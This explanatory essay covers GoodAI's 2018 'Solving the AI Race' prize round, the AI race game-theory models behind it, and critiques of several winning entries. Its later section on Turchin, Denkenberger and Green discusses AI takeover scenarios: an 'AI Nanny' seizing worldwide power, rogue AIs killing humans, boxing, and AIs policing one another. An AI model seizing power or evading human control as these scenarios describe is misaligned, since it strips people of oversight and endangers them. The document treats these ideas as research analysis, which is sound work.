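# GoodAI's "Solving the AI Race" prize round (2018) and what it produced

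## What was the "Solving the AI Race" round, and why did an AGI company run it?

From 18 January to 18 May 2018, GoodAI, a Prague company that was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), ran a contest called "Solving the AI Race". AGI means an AI system able to do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. An AI race here means a competition to build powerful AI first, in which competitors gain by cutting back on safety. GoodAI offered $15,000 for proposals to make the competition to build AGI less dangerous. The contest drew 59 submissions, and six won prizes that July.

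### GoodAI and the General AI Challenge

Marek Rosa, a programmer who had made his money in video games, founded GoodAI in January 2014. His studio, Keen Software House, had sold over two million copies of *Space Engineers*, and he put $10 million of his own money into GoodAI, according to the biography attached to his announcement of the round, *Launch of “Solving the AI Race” round of the General AI Challenge* (Rosa, 2018). By the time of the announcement, GoodAI had about 20 researchers. They wanted AGI to arrive. *Solving the AI Race*, a set of slides for a March 2018 talk by GoodAI's chief operating officer, described AGI as "the ultimate leverage in solving humanity's direst problems" (Afanasjeva, 2018).

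The General AI Challenge was a series of prize contests that GoodAI launched in February 2017 with an announced fund of $5 million. The first round was for programs that learn gradually, building new skills on old ones. *Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge* (Rosa, 2017) reported that it drew 13 submissions and had no outright winner, and that four finalists shared $7,000. "Solving the AI Race" was the second round and the first that called for no programming. Its prize money was 0.3 percent of the announced fund.

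### Why a race might make AGI less safe

The organisers took their worry largely from *Racing to the Precipice*, a short game theory paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford first issued it as a technical report in 2013, and it appeared as an article in 2016. Both of the workshop reports that GoodAI's staff helped to write in 2017 cite the article.

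In their model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a ceiling μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster. When μ is low, teams differ little in skill, and a team can win by skimping on safety.

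Armstrong and colleagues then solved for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team gains by changing only its own choice. When no team knows any capability, even its own, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it also runs an extra risk ε in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that value exceeds 1. With μ = 1 and maximum enmity, the chance of disaster is therefore 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. If the enmity between the two teams is halved, the chance falls to zero.

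More surprisingly, the risk rises when teams learn how capable they are. In the same two-team example, it goes from one half to two thirds, whether each team knows only its own capability or everyone's. When all teams' capabilities are public, the leading team takes only as many precautions as it can while staying ahead of the second, which is very few if the second is close behind. Adding teams increases the risk in most cases. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. More teams then reduce the risk, because only weak teams skimp on precautions and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

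The percentages follow from the model's assumptions, above all that precautions slow a team down and that one team takes the prize, so none of this is evidence about how large the danger is. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts every team equally. If an accident hurt the other teams less than the one that caused it, teams would have less reason to sacrifice safety to win, so the model probably overstates the risk of accidents that stay local.

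Armstrong's result about the number of teams has held up better than the one about information. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also finds that additional labs make each lab race harder, as long as the total hazard does not depend on how many labs there are. But in Gan's model, labs slow to the pace they would agree on jointly if all of them publish their capability findings at once, since nobody can then get ahead. This is compatible with Armstrong's result, because the teams in Armstrong's model learn how strong their rivals are without gaining any of that strength. A 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh is harder to reconcile with it because, according to Gan, they find that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to hold back. Whether secrecy helps seems to depend a great deal on how one models the race.

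### Two workshops and a change of title

GoodAI prepared the round through the AI Roadmap Institute, which it had founded to study and compare routes to human-level AI. The first workshop, held at GoodAI's Prague office on 29 May 2017, had six participants. One was Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Armstrong and colleagues had thanked him in their report for helpful discussions.

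The six used two kinds of "roadmap", or diagram of how events might unfold. The first is a line of successive states of affairs, with the main actors, their actions and the risk factors shown around each state. They used this for the years before anyone has AGI. The second is a branching diagram whose nodes are states and whose links are decisions by a company, a government or a rogue actor. GoodAI had drawn one before the workshop. It starts when a hypothetical company, C1, has just developed AGI, follows C1's dilemmas, and marks the possible outcomes in traffic-light colours.

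The discussion stayed mostly with the years before AGI because the participants were focused on prevention. In *Avoiding the Precipice*, Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues (2017) report that tracing the dilemmas of different actors often led to the conclusion that cooperation could spread safety measures and make the race less intense. They suggested starting where commercial stakes are low, for instance with joint work between safety researchers and industry. They also raised the idea of an "AI safety helpline", from which any developer could get help without disclosing what it was building. They offered their roadmaps as a few vivid examples from a wide range of futures, without assigning probabilities to them.

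The planned contest was called "AI Race Avoidance" until after a second workshop, held on 13 October 2017 at the Tokyo office of Araya. Fourteen people took part, including Araya's founder, Ryota Kanai. Some doubted that a race was bad at all. They argued that competition occurs almost everywhere, helps people focus and brings out the best solutions, while too much compromise can dilute a plan until it has no effect and nobody wants it. Another concern was that alarm in the media would bring needlessly strict regulation. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership, who wrote up the meeting for GoodAI, concluded that the aim should be to guide or manage the race and that the title would probably have to change. Rosa had announced a November launch, but they moved it to 18 January 2018 so that more partners and the public could help design the round.

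The argument for competition is reasonable as far as it goes, but it does not address how competition affects precautions, which was the concern of Armstrong and colleagues in the model the organisers cited. In that model the most capable team wins, as the argument for competition assumes, but pressure from its rivals can lead it to take very few precautions. GoodAI was also a competitor, and a competitor gives up less by managing a race than by staying out of it. The company had at least been open about its dislike of heavy regulation. Both workshop reports present public discussion partly as a way to keep regulation from going too far.

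Two of the people in Tokyo, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave, who directs the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, had a different objection to the name. Their paper is dated 15 November 2017, a month after the workshop. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) treats talk of a race as a risk in its own right, alongside the risk from an actual race. They warn of corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict, and look for other ways of describing the rush to powerful AI that would encourage collaboration. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) takes up the point, arguing that a race makes safety precautions and cooperation less likely "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality".

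GoodAI did not resolve this concern by changing the title, because it dropped only "avoidance" and kept "race", the word that troubled Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh. They accepted that the rhetoric reflected real changes, such as companies competing for a small pool of researchers and China announcing ambitions for global leadership. It is also hard to see how a contest on this subject could have avoided the word.

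Their claim was a conjecture about how governments and companies would respond to talk of a race, and it remains difficult to test. Such talk has certainly spread. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe a belief in the United States that a race with China is already under way, and judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on research that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, traces the story to technology companies that promote it in advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. This fits the 2018 warning, but the commercial rivalry behind the talk would have pushed the same companies to hurry anyway, so the evidence does not show what effect the talk itself had.

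### What GoodAI asked for

GoodAI named two harms in the round. Developers and other key stakeholders might neglect safety procedures or break agreements to deploy sooner, and a select few might keep the benefits of the technology. Armstrong's model covers only the first. A race could end with a safe AGI whose owners share none of its benefits, and a proposal that dealt with one harm could easily leave the other unaddressed.

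GoodAI accepted almost any kind of thinking on the subject. Its *Solving the AI Race* page lists policies or strategies that someone could act on at once, answers to particular questions about the race, frameworks for analysing it, roadmaps, and "meta-solutions", or better ways to approach the problem. Each entry needed an English summary of at most two pages and could add a fuller text of any length. Entrants gave GoodAI permission to publish their work. Rosa had also assembled an advisory board of 17, with members from Facebook, Microsoft, Tencent and the Future of Humanity Institute, to help shape the round. Danaylov (2018) posted the launch announcement, *GoodAI launches “Solving the AI Race” round of the General AI Challenge*, in which one board member, the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, argued for the round on the grounds that under race conditions researchers trade "getting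 it done right" for "getting it done right now".

The round drew 194 registrations from 41 countries and 59 submissions. The gradual-learning round had drawn more than 500 registrations but only 13 submissions, probably because a functioning AI agent takes more work than an essay.

### Who judged, and on what

Rosa (2018) explained in *Solving the AI Race finalists* that GoodAI's staff read all 59 entries and drew up an anonymised shortlist. Five judges then scored the shortlist independently before meeting to count the scores. GoodAI named the judges as Danit Gal of Keio University, who had attended the Tokyo workshop; Yampolskiy, of the University of Louisville; Virginia Dignum of Delft University of Technology; Rodolfo Rosini, a partner at the investment firm Zeroth.ai; and Rosa himself. Anonymity protected entrants from the judges' prejudices about names, but GoodAI took part in both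 stages, through its staff in the first and Rosa, its chief executive, in the second.

In 2017, Afanasjeva and colleagues had described a plan with two prizes. A jury of experts would award the first. A group of industry leaders would then review the experts' ten best entries, add a few of their own choice, and award the second for "business acceptance". By 2018 a single panel did all the judging, and acceptance had become one item on the score sheet. GoodAI therefore lost the chance to hear from industry leaders which proposals they would accept, and relied on three academics, an investor and the head of one AGI company to estimate what the rest of the industry would accept.

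The judges gave each entry 0 to 3 points on each of five criteria:

- **Impact:** how far the solution could raise the chances of a good future for humanity. Ambitious entries do well here.
- **Feasibility:** how practical it would be to carry out, which favours modest steps through institutions that already exist.
- **Acceptance:** how likely the actors involved are to agree. For a strategy this meant whether they would publicly pledge to follow it, and for a framework, how easily they could adopt it.
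- **Integrity:** how ethical the solution is. Ideally it should put no actor at a disadvantage and should respect a diversity of values.
- **Novelty:** whether anyone had suggested it before.

An entry could hardly do well on all five criteria. An idea that nobody has suggested before is novel, but it has no track record by which to judge its feasibility. A licensing scheme borrowed from another industry has a track record but is less novel. Binding limits on developers might earn a 3 for impact and a 0 for acceptance, because the developers who most need limits would lose the most from them. The integrity criterion counted against any plan in which one coalition builds AGI first and shuts out the others, even if that coalition would be careful. Although a framework alone does not make anyone safer, frameworks did better on acceptance because adopting one requires very little of a company.

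The judging criteria did not include whether an entry's reasoning was sound. A judge could mark down a bad argument under impact or feasibility, but an entrant could score well without producing evidence or answering objections. Neither Rosa's post nor GoodAI's page for the round gives the scores or the length of the shortlist, so outsiders cannot tell which criteria decided the result or how close the other entries came.

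### The six winners

On 18 July 2018 Rosa announced three "top scoring solutions" and three runners-up. Worley (2018), in *Solving the AI Race Finalists*, one of the winners, posted the list the next day:

| Entry | Author | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| *Solving the Artificial Intelligence Race* | Kesavan Athimoolam | $3,000 |
| *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* | Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger | $3,000 |
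| *A Theory of International AI Coordination* | Ehrik L. Aldana | $3,000 |
| *Framework for managing risks related to emergence of AI/AGI* | David Klimek | $2,000 |
| *Avoiding AGI Races Through Self-Regulation* | Gordon Worley | $2,000 |
| *The AI Engineers' Guild* | Morris Stuttard and Anastasia Slabukho | $2,000 |

GoodAI's own site gives a different result. Its page for the round and its *Round results* page both list Klimek twice, once among the runners-up and once among the top solutions. The top-solutions entry carries the biography of a mechanical engineer at the University of Alaska Fairbanks who directs the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters. That is David Denkenberger, Turchin's co-author, and an editor probably confused the two Davids. The extra listing cannot be a separate prize, because four prizes of $3,000 and three of $2,000 would total $18,000, and GoodAI awarded $15,000.

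## What did the two game-theory entries argue, and does the reasoning hold?

Two of the six winners used game theory, Ehrik Aldana to study rivalry between states and Gordon Worley to study rivalry between companies. Each set out the payoffs, meaning what two rivals stand to gain or lose by cooperating on safety, and asked how to change them so that cooperating would be the better choice. They were right to look at the payoffs, but both made mistakes in working them out, and some of the mistakes affect their advice.

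### Aldana's two states and four games

Aldana expected governments to take over the development of advanced AI because of its military value, and thought the United States and China likeliest to get there first. Each state decides whether to keep to a "coordination regime", an agreement between states that sets, monitors and enforces AI safety standards, or to defect by building AI outside it. A payoff matrix is a table of what each player gets for every combination of choices. With two players and two choices there are four combinations, and the name of the game depends on how the players rank them. Here is one state's ranking in each of Aldana's four games, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst):

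| Game | Both cooperate | It alone defects | Only the rival defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Deadlock | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is better for a player whatever the other does, yet two defectors end up worse off than two cooperators. Defecting is also dominant in Deadlock, but both players prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation, so a treaty to cooperate would not help them. In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each wants to swerve only if the other won't. In a Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone, and each wants to do whatever the other does.

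Aldana misdescribes two of these games. The paper calls cooperation the dominant strategy in a Stag Hunt, but under the rankings, a player whose partner defects gets 2 by defecting and only 1 by cooperating. It also says that a rational player in Chicken should expect to cooperate, but under the rankings, a player whose opponent cooperates does best by defecting.

Which game the two states are playing depends on what they believe. Aldana gives each state a perceived chance that a given project will produce beneficial AI and another that it will produce harmful AI. Each state also has a size for the benefit (b) and the harm (h), and a share (d) of any benefits the regime produces. The states divide the benefit, but each suffers the full harm.

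In the Chicken example, both states put the benefit at 10 and the harm at 9. They think a state working alone is equally likely to produce harmful or beneficial AI, while the regime has a 90 percent chance of a good result. They would split the regime's benefits equally.

- **Both cooperate:** each expects 0.9 × 10 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 9 = 3.6.
- **One defects:** the defector keeps its 3.6 from the regime, since it is cheating in secret, and adds the value of its own project, 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 9 = 0.5. It gets 4.1. The cooperator has to subtract the harm it expects from that project, 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, and is left with −0.9.
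- **Both defect:** the regime is gone. Each gets 0.5 from its own project and loses 4.5 to its rival's, which makes −4.

So each state would like to be the only defector, but if its rival has already defected, it does better to stay in and accept a payoff of −0.9.

### The missing Stag Hunt

Aldana's formulas reduce to three quantities, which makes it possible to work out when each game arises. Aldana did not do this calculation. Let R be what a state gets when both cooperate, X the net expected value of its own separate project, and H the harm it expects from its rival's project. Its four payoffs are then R if both cooperate, R + X if it alone defects, R − H if only the rival defects, and X − H if both defect. Defecting gains it X against a cooperator and X − R against a defector. As long as R and H are positive, the game depends only on the size of X:

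- below 0, cooperation is dominant;
- between 0 and R, the game is Chicken;
- between R and R + H, it is a Prisoner's Dilemma;
- above R + H, it is Deadlock.

The list does not include a Stag Hunt. In a Stag Hunt, defecting is worse than cooperating if the other side cooperates, so X must be below 0, and better if the other side defects, so X must be above R. Both can hold only if R is negative, which means that the states expect the regime to do net harm and so seem to have little reason to negotiate it.

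Aldana presents a numerical Stag Hunt, with harm at 17 and benefit at 7, but cooperation is dominant for both states, so neither has a reason to defect even if it fears the other will. If State B cooperates, State A gets 0.19 by cooperating and −4.81 by defecting. If B defects, A gets −4.91 by cooperating and −10.1 by defecting. B gets 2.71 by cooperating and 2.51 by defecting if A cooperates, and −7.49 by cooperating and −10.4 by defecting if A defects.

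The mislabelling matters because in a real Stag Hunt, fear alone can start a race. Two states can both know that the treaty is the best outcome for them and still race because each suspects that the other is about to. Reassurance and inspections are most useful in that situation. If cooperation is dominant, suspicion gives neither state a reason to race, so they hardly need a treaty. In Chicken, reassurance can backfire, because a state that is convinced its rival will cooperate can expect 4.1 instead of 3.6 from defecting.

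The Stag Hunt disappears because Aldana lets a cheat keep its share of the regime's benefits, which is reasonable if nobody detects the cheating. If one defection instead ends the regime, a lone defector gets only X and the state it betrayed gets −H. The whole range from 0 to R, which was Chicken, then becomes a true Stag Hunt, because the prospect of collapse removes the temptation to cheat. With the numbers from the Chicken example, mutual cooperation still pays 3.6, but defecting alone pays 0.5, being the only cooperator pays −4.5, and mutual defection pays −4. Each state should now cooperate unless it thinks its rival is more than 86 percent likely to defect.

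Several later analyses do find a Stag Hunt. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the race to superintelligence a "trust dilemma", another name for the same game, because racing would raise the risks of great power war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also finds one, by assuming that cooperation lowers these risks enough to make joint restraint better than racing alone. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, derive the condition under which the race is a Stag Hunt. In their model, the first country to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. A country that develops at a normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x, less than one half, of coming first. If either country accelerates, both lose c. Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore raises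 a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting c. If that gain is more than c, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If it is less, the game is a Stag Hunt, in which joint caution and joint acceleration are both stable but joint caution is better for both countries.

Abraham and colleagues reach a different result from Aldana because they assume that c is the same whether one country accelerates or two, so once a rival has accelerated, joining it adds no danger. In Aldana's model, each project adds its own danger, so a state can be better off holding back even when its rival doesn't. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post, also assumes that only the winner's AI matters. On that assumption, if a state thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, it faces a Stag Hunt once it puts the chance of catastrophe above 10 percent. The post's author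 concedes in the comments that if the loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe, joint restraint can become the only stable outcome over part of the range.

Aldana is probably closer to the truth, at least if racing leads both sides to cut precautions, as in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Aldana cites their model for the claim that a project is more dangerous when both states are racing, but then assumes in the worked examples that it is equally dangerous either way. Including the added danger would widen the range for Chicken and make a Stag Hunt even harder to get.

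A more serious omission is that nobody in Aldana's model can lose the race. Aldana argues that a first-mover advantage will decide the winner, yet the formulas allow two defectors to both succeed and each collect the full benefit. The Deadlock example depends on this. Its benefit is 13 and its harm 7, each state gives either project a 70 percent chance of going well, and each gets 4.9 if both defect and 3.125 if both cooperate. If only one of them could win, each with an even chance, and only the winner's AI were built, mutual defection would be worth 0.5 × 0.7 × 13 − 0.3 × 7 = 2.45 to each. Both would then prefer the treaty, so the game would no longer be a Deadlock.

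### Changing the perceived payoffs

Aldana's main advice is to change the game by changing what states believe about the payoffs, for instance by persuading the public or the elite that AI could be catastrophic. If the game remains a Prisoner's Dilemma, Aldana says states should focus on verification and enforcement, and one state might signal restraint on its own, perhaps by banning AI weapons development at home. If it remains a Stag Hunt, they should negotiate before the opportunity passes, and a head of state could help by publicly and dramatically acknowledging the danger and offering to talk. Aldana has no strategy for Chicken and expects it to be rare, because Aldana treats the game as a single moment when both states have a superintelligence ready to release. But under the paper's own formulas, Chicken covers every case in which a separate project is worth something but less than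 the regime.

How well persuasion works depends on how much safer the regime is than going it alone. In the Chicken example, the regime cuts the chance of harm from 50 percent to 10. Raising the perceived harm from 9 to just over 10 makes a separate project worthless and cooperation dominant. In the Deadlock example, the regime cuts the chance of harm only from 30 percent to 25. Raising the perceived harm from 7 to a little over 12 turns Deadlock into a Prisoner's Dilemma, which is an improvement. But defecting remains dominant until the harm passes 30, and by 19.5 the states already expect the regime itself to do net harm. Alarm about AI does little good unless states also believe that the treaty would make AI safer, and Aldana gives much less attention to that.

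Aldana admits that a third power could undermine a two-player theory and that even the states would struggle to quantify their beliefs. The theory also leaves out incomplete information, wider diplomacy and repeated play. Later studies reach different conclusions about how repetition affects cooperation. Abraham and colleagues let two countries invest round after round until one reaches AGI, and find that cooperation is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely in any one round and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China and finds that repeated play makes the competition worse, though accumulating risks could still create conditions for cooperation.

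Which game best describes a race can even depend on how far ahead the players look. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a race whose individual rounds are a Deadlock, with 2 points each for mutual unsafe play and 1 each for mutual safe play. Over the whole race, two safe players expect 59 points each. Two unsafe players expect 68 each, multiplied by the chance that they don't lose everything along the way. Once the accumulated risk of losing everything passes about 13 percent, mutual safe play has the higher expected score, even though playing unsafe is the better choice in every round.

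### Worley's industry body

Worley wanted companies to regulate themselves through a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a non-governmental body that an industry sets up to make and enforce rules for its own members. *Avoiding AGI races through self-regulation*, an October 2018 preprint that expands Worley's prize entry, gives as examples the American Medical Association, the American Bar Association and the US Green Building Council, which certifies buildings. An SRO for AGI could certify developers' safety work, direct money to safety research and stay politically neutral. Worley also recognised that it might shut out qualified researchers or make people think more was being done about safety than really was.

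The argument for it rests on an example. Two companies each spend $1 trillion to develop AGI, and the market is worth $4 trillion. A company that gets there first takes the whole market and makes $3 trillion, while the other loses its $1 trillion. If they tie, they split the market and make $1 trillion each. Worley supposes that they agree to tie, so that both can take their time over safety, and that each then has to decide whether to honour the agreement or race in secret. One company's profits, in trillions of dollars, are:

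| | Rival cooperates | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **It cooperates** | 1 | −1 |
| **It races** | 3 | 1 |

On these figures, racing is worth $2 trillion more than cooperating, whatever the rival does, so Worley is correct to conclude that penalties for racing must exceed $2 trillion.

But each company makes $1 trillion whether both race or both cooperate. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the players would sign a contract to punish defection because it leaves both better off. By signing one, Worley's companies would risk a $2 trillion penalty and gain nothing. Everyone else bears the loss from racing, so the pressure to form an SRO has to come from outside the industry.

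Worley puts this outside loss in another table, which sets humanity's payoff at plus infinity if both companies cooperate and minus infinity if either races. The infinities make the point forcefully, but they leave the expected value undefined whenever both outcomes are possible, so nobody could use the table to prefer a 1 percent risk of disaster to a 50 percent one. A partial reduction in risk is most of what a real SRO could hope to achieve.

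### Could an SRO impose the penalty?

Worley lists five ways to make racing cost more:

- inspections that show each company that the other is cooperating
- financial penalties written into contracts
- social sanctions through public campaigns
- sharing discoveries between companies
- compulsory shutdown of any AGI that a company builds outside the agreement

Worley expects that an SRO would need several of these measures at once, in case some fail. If an SRO caught only half of secret racers, the penalty would have to rise above $4 trillion, the value of the entire market. Shutdown would be enough by itself if it were certain, since a racer would lose its $1 trillion and sell nothing. But it is also the measure that a private association is least able to impose on an unwilling company.

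In November 2018, after the prizes, Worley replaced the round numbers with estimates. The revised version of *Avoiding AGI races through self-regulation* takes the combined GDP of the G20 countries, multiplies it by labour's share of about 60 percent, and gets a market of $38 billion a year. Over a 20-year patent, that comes to $760 billion. With a 30 percent return on research, AGI would cost $585 billion to develop and bring a profit of $175 billion, and the necessary penalty would be more than $380 billion.

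These figures are a thousand times too small. Worley puts the G20's GDP at $64 billion when it was about $64 trillion. The corrected penalty is more than $380 trillion, almost six years of the G20's output, and no contract could make a company pay that.

Worley also gets the payoff for a tie wrong, giving each company $87.5 billion, half of the profit. If both have spent $585 billion and they split a $760 billion market, each loses $205 billion. The payoffs as printed also don't support the $380 billion penalty, which Worley gets by averaging the gain from racing over an even chance that the rival races. Racing gains a company $87.5 billion if its rival cooperates, but $672.5 billion if its rival races. A penalty just above $380 billion would therefore create a Stag Hunt, in which a company that expects its rival to race still does better by racing. To make cooperation dominant, the penalty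 would have to exceed $672.5 billion.

The figure of $87.5 billion would be right if the two companies split the cost of a single project. If cooperating meant sharing a project this way, while racers each paid the full cost, cooperators would make $87.5 billion each and racers who tied would lose $205 billion each. That would be a true Prisoner's Dilemma, which a penalty above $380 billion would solve, and the companies would have their own reason to join an SRO. Worley does not propose joint development, though it would give an SRO something to offer its members.

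### Who would join?

Worley posted a summary of the idea behind *Avoiding AI Races Through Self-Regulation* (2018) to the Effective Altruism Forum on 12 March, while the round was still open. In the comments, a reader asked what would stop the last of ten organisations from going ahead without oversight if the other nine had joined the self-regulatory organisation (SRO). The reader added that membership might slow companies down, giving them a reason to stay out. Worley replied that members could share patents and trade secrets, that outsiders might face social and possibly legal penalties, and that the SRO could act as a cartel and lock them out of the market, as many professional bodies do.

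Shared secrets are the best of these answers, because they could make members faster as well as safer. The threat of a lockout is weaker. In Worley's own example the winner takes the whole market, so members could hardly shut it out afterwards, and a cartel would risk breaking competition law. Worley also told the reader that an SRO would be a step towards legal oversight, since governments could later give an existing body official powers. That would be a considerable change, because Worley's proposal begins without statutory authority, mandatory membership or government oversight, the features that, according to an article in Lawfare, separate the SROs used in US finance from voluntary self-regulation.

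By November Worley had largely conceded the point about membership. He wrote in the revised preprint that professions usually regulate themselves to keep governments from doing it, and that the public was then more worried about problems such as biased algorithms than about extinction. An SRO founded in 2018 might therefore have failed to attract members. Worley now advised planning for one, to be ready when the politics changed. He also acknowledged that, after the 2008 crisis, self-regulation in finance was widely thought to have failed the public.

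Worley names ten organisations that might take on the job. Seven are research centres or charities: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, the Future of Life Institute, the Center for Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Systems, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. These have no AI companies as members, so they have nobody to discipline. Worley also suggests the World Economic Forum's council on AI and robotics, and the International Telecommunications Union, a United Nations agency that doesn't fit the definition of an SRO. The Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded in 2016, comes closest to fitting it.

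None of the penalties available to a self-regulatory organization (SRO) could restrain an army. Worley acknowledges that states would have to enforce some of them, and that militaries may be in the race themselves. An SRO might therefore not be enough without an intergovernmental partner such as the United Nations. Worley would have the SRO deal with companies and universities, where it could move faster, and leave states' incentives to the intergovernmental partner. That partner would face the bargaining problem that Aldana tried to model.

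## What did the other four winning entries propose?

A reader had asked Worley what would stop the last of ten organisations from going ahead alone. Alexey Turchin, a Moscow writer on existential risk, and the engineer David Denkenberger devoted their entry to that problem and won a top prize. It surveyed ways to make every AI in the world safe, including those whose developers haven't joined any agreement. With Brian Patrick Green, of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University, they turned it into an article for a 2019 special issue of the journal *Big Data and Cognitive Computing*.

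### Why one safe AI is not enough

In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) call a solution "local" if it makes one AI safe and "global" if it makes any AI on Earth safe. Local solutions include giving a system human values and "boxing" it, or confining it so that it cannot act on the outside world. A worldwide ban is a global solution. By their count, most published proposals are local.

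Even if one laboratory builds an AI that reliably does what people want, another can still build one that doesn't. The article describes two ways the first success could protect everyone. An international agreement could make all developers use the safe method, or the first safe AI could become powerful enough to control all the others. An agreement would face the bargaining problem that Aldana studied, and the second option would mean that somebody takes over the world. According to the article, the team with the best safety method is also unlikely to be the one that builds the first AGI.

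Their argument assumes that one dangerous AI could do worldwide harm before anyone stopped it. If safe AIs could contain a dangerous one, it would be enough for most AIs to be safe.

### From no AI to many

Turchin and colleagues sort global solutions into four classes, mainly by how many advanced AIs would eventually exist.

The first class is "no AI". One example is a ban on self-improving AI, enforced by a United Nations agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The agency would have to act faster than the IAEA and be able to use force, possibly including nuclear weapons, against countries that refused. The paper concludes that such an agency would amount to a world government for containing AI, and that countries would not support one on the basis of theory alone. According to the paper, only a spectacular accident could change that,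 such as an AI virus that crashed hundreds of aircraft into nuclear power plants. Closing the world's chip factories, which the paper puts at about 200, would be a simpler way to slow AI down, but it would also need global agreement, and enough computers to build AI may already exist.

In the second class, one AI prevents the creation of any others. The main example is AI researcher Ben Goertzel's "AI Nanny", which would be somewhat more intelligent than people and would use worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots to keep order while people worked out how to build something more powerful safely. Turchin and colleagues repeat Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's objection that making the Nanny safe would mean solving almost all the safety problems of a self-improving AI. They add that the Nanny would still have to acquire its power somehow. A world government could grant it, but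 they see little prospect of one forming peacefully. If an American AI seized power instead, it would have to stop a Chinese project, which could be an act of war, and China might launch a nuclear strike first. Even announcing such a plan would make a race worse by raising what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, since a team would mind a rival's success more if the rival's AI were going to rule it.

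The paper's last line of defence also belongs to this class. People could commit now to having any future friendly AI simulate the most likely kinds of rogue AI and switch off those that were not kind to humans. A real rogue AI could not then be sure it was not in a simulation, and since it would gain little by killing humans, it might spare them. The idea comes from Rolf Nelson, and the authors expect it to work only on an AI that already dominates the world.

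The third class relies on many AIs to police each other. In the proposed "open net", laboratories share their ideas, data and results, so none gets far ahead and several reach self-improving AI at about the same time. Their AIs then watch one another and combine against any that tries to grow without limit, much as an immune system attacks a cancer. Outsiders are at a disadvantage because they miss some of what members share. For this to work, the members must settle their conflicts peacefully and together stay more intelligent than any rogue for long enough to stop it. Turchin and colleagues acknowledge Bostrom's objection that openness could speed up dangerous research, and worry that a rogue developer could use the shared results to get ahead. One AI might also make a virus that killed everyone before the others could respond. They answer that many AIs could "probably" keep enough control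 over each other, but they do little to support this assumption, on which the whole class depends.

An open net also conflicts with the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that more teams usually mean more risk. The article cites that finding, estimates very roughly 100 AI teams, with about ten doing most of the research, and concludes that more may not be needed. Armstrong's other warning, about teams knowing each other's capabilities, is less of a problem here because members of the net would share the results themselves, as in Gan's model.

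The fourth class joins humans to AI. One version is an "upload", a working computer copy of a human mind that runs faster than a brain. Its appeal is that an upload already has human values, so nobody has to give them to a machine. It requires a technology that the authors consider far off, if possible at all, and a person everyone else can trust with the power. They also raise Bostrom's problem of a "second transition", in which a stronger AI emerges inside the system and no longer needs the humans. To prevent that, they would add AI police, the main safeguard of the third class.

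### Which outcomes are acceptable?

Turchin and colleagues rank the possible results by human well-being:

1. **Last man:** at least one person survives, perhaps as an upload or in a "zoo".
2. **AI survivors:** a group survives and may be able to rebuild civilisation to some extent.
3. **No AI:** AI causes no global catastrophe, because nobody has built an AI that could.
4. **Better now:** civilisation continues much as it is, with benefits such as cures for diseases and slower ageing. This probably involves an AI Nanny.
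5. **Infinite good:** a benevolent superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, makes life as good as it can be, in ways nobody can now imagine.

They accept the last three. They reject the first two because these would involve unimaginable suffering and a risk of extinction.

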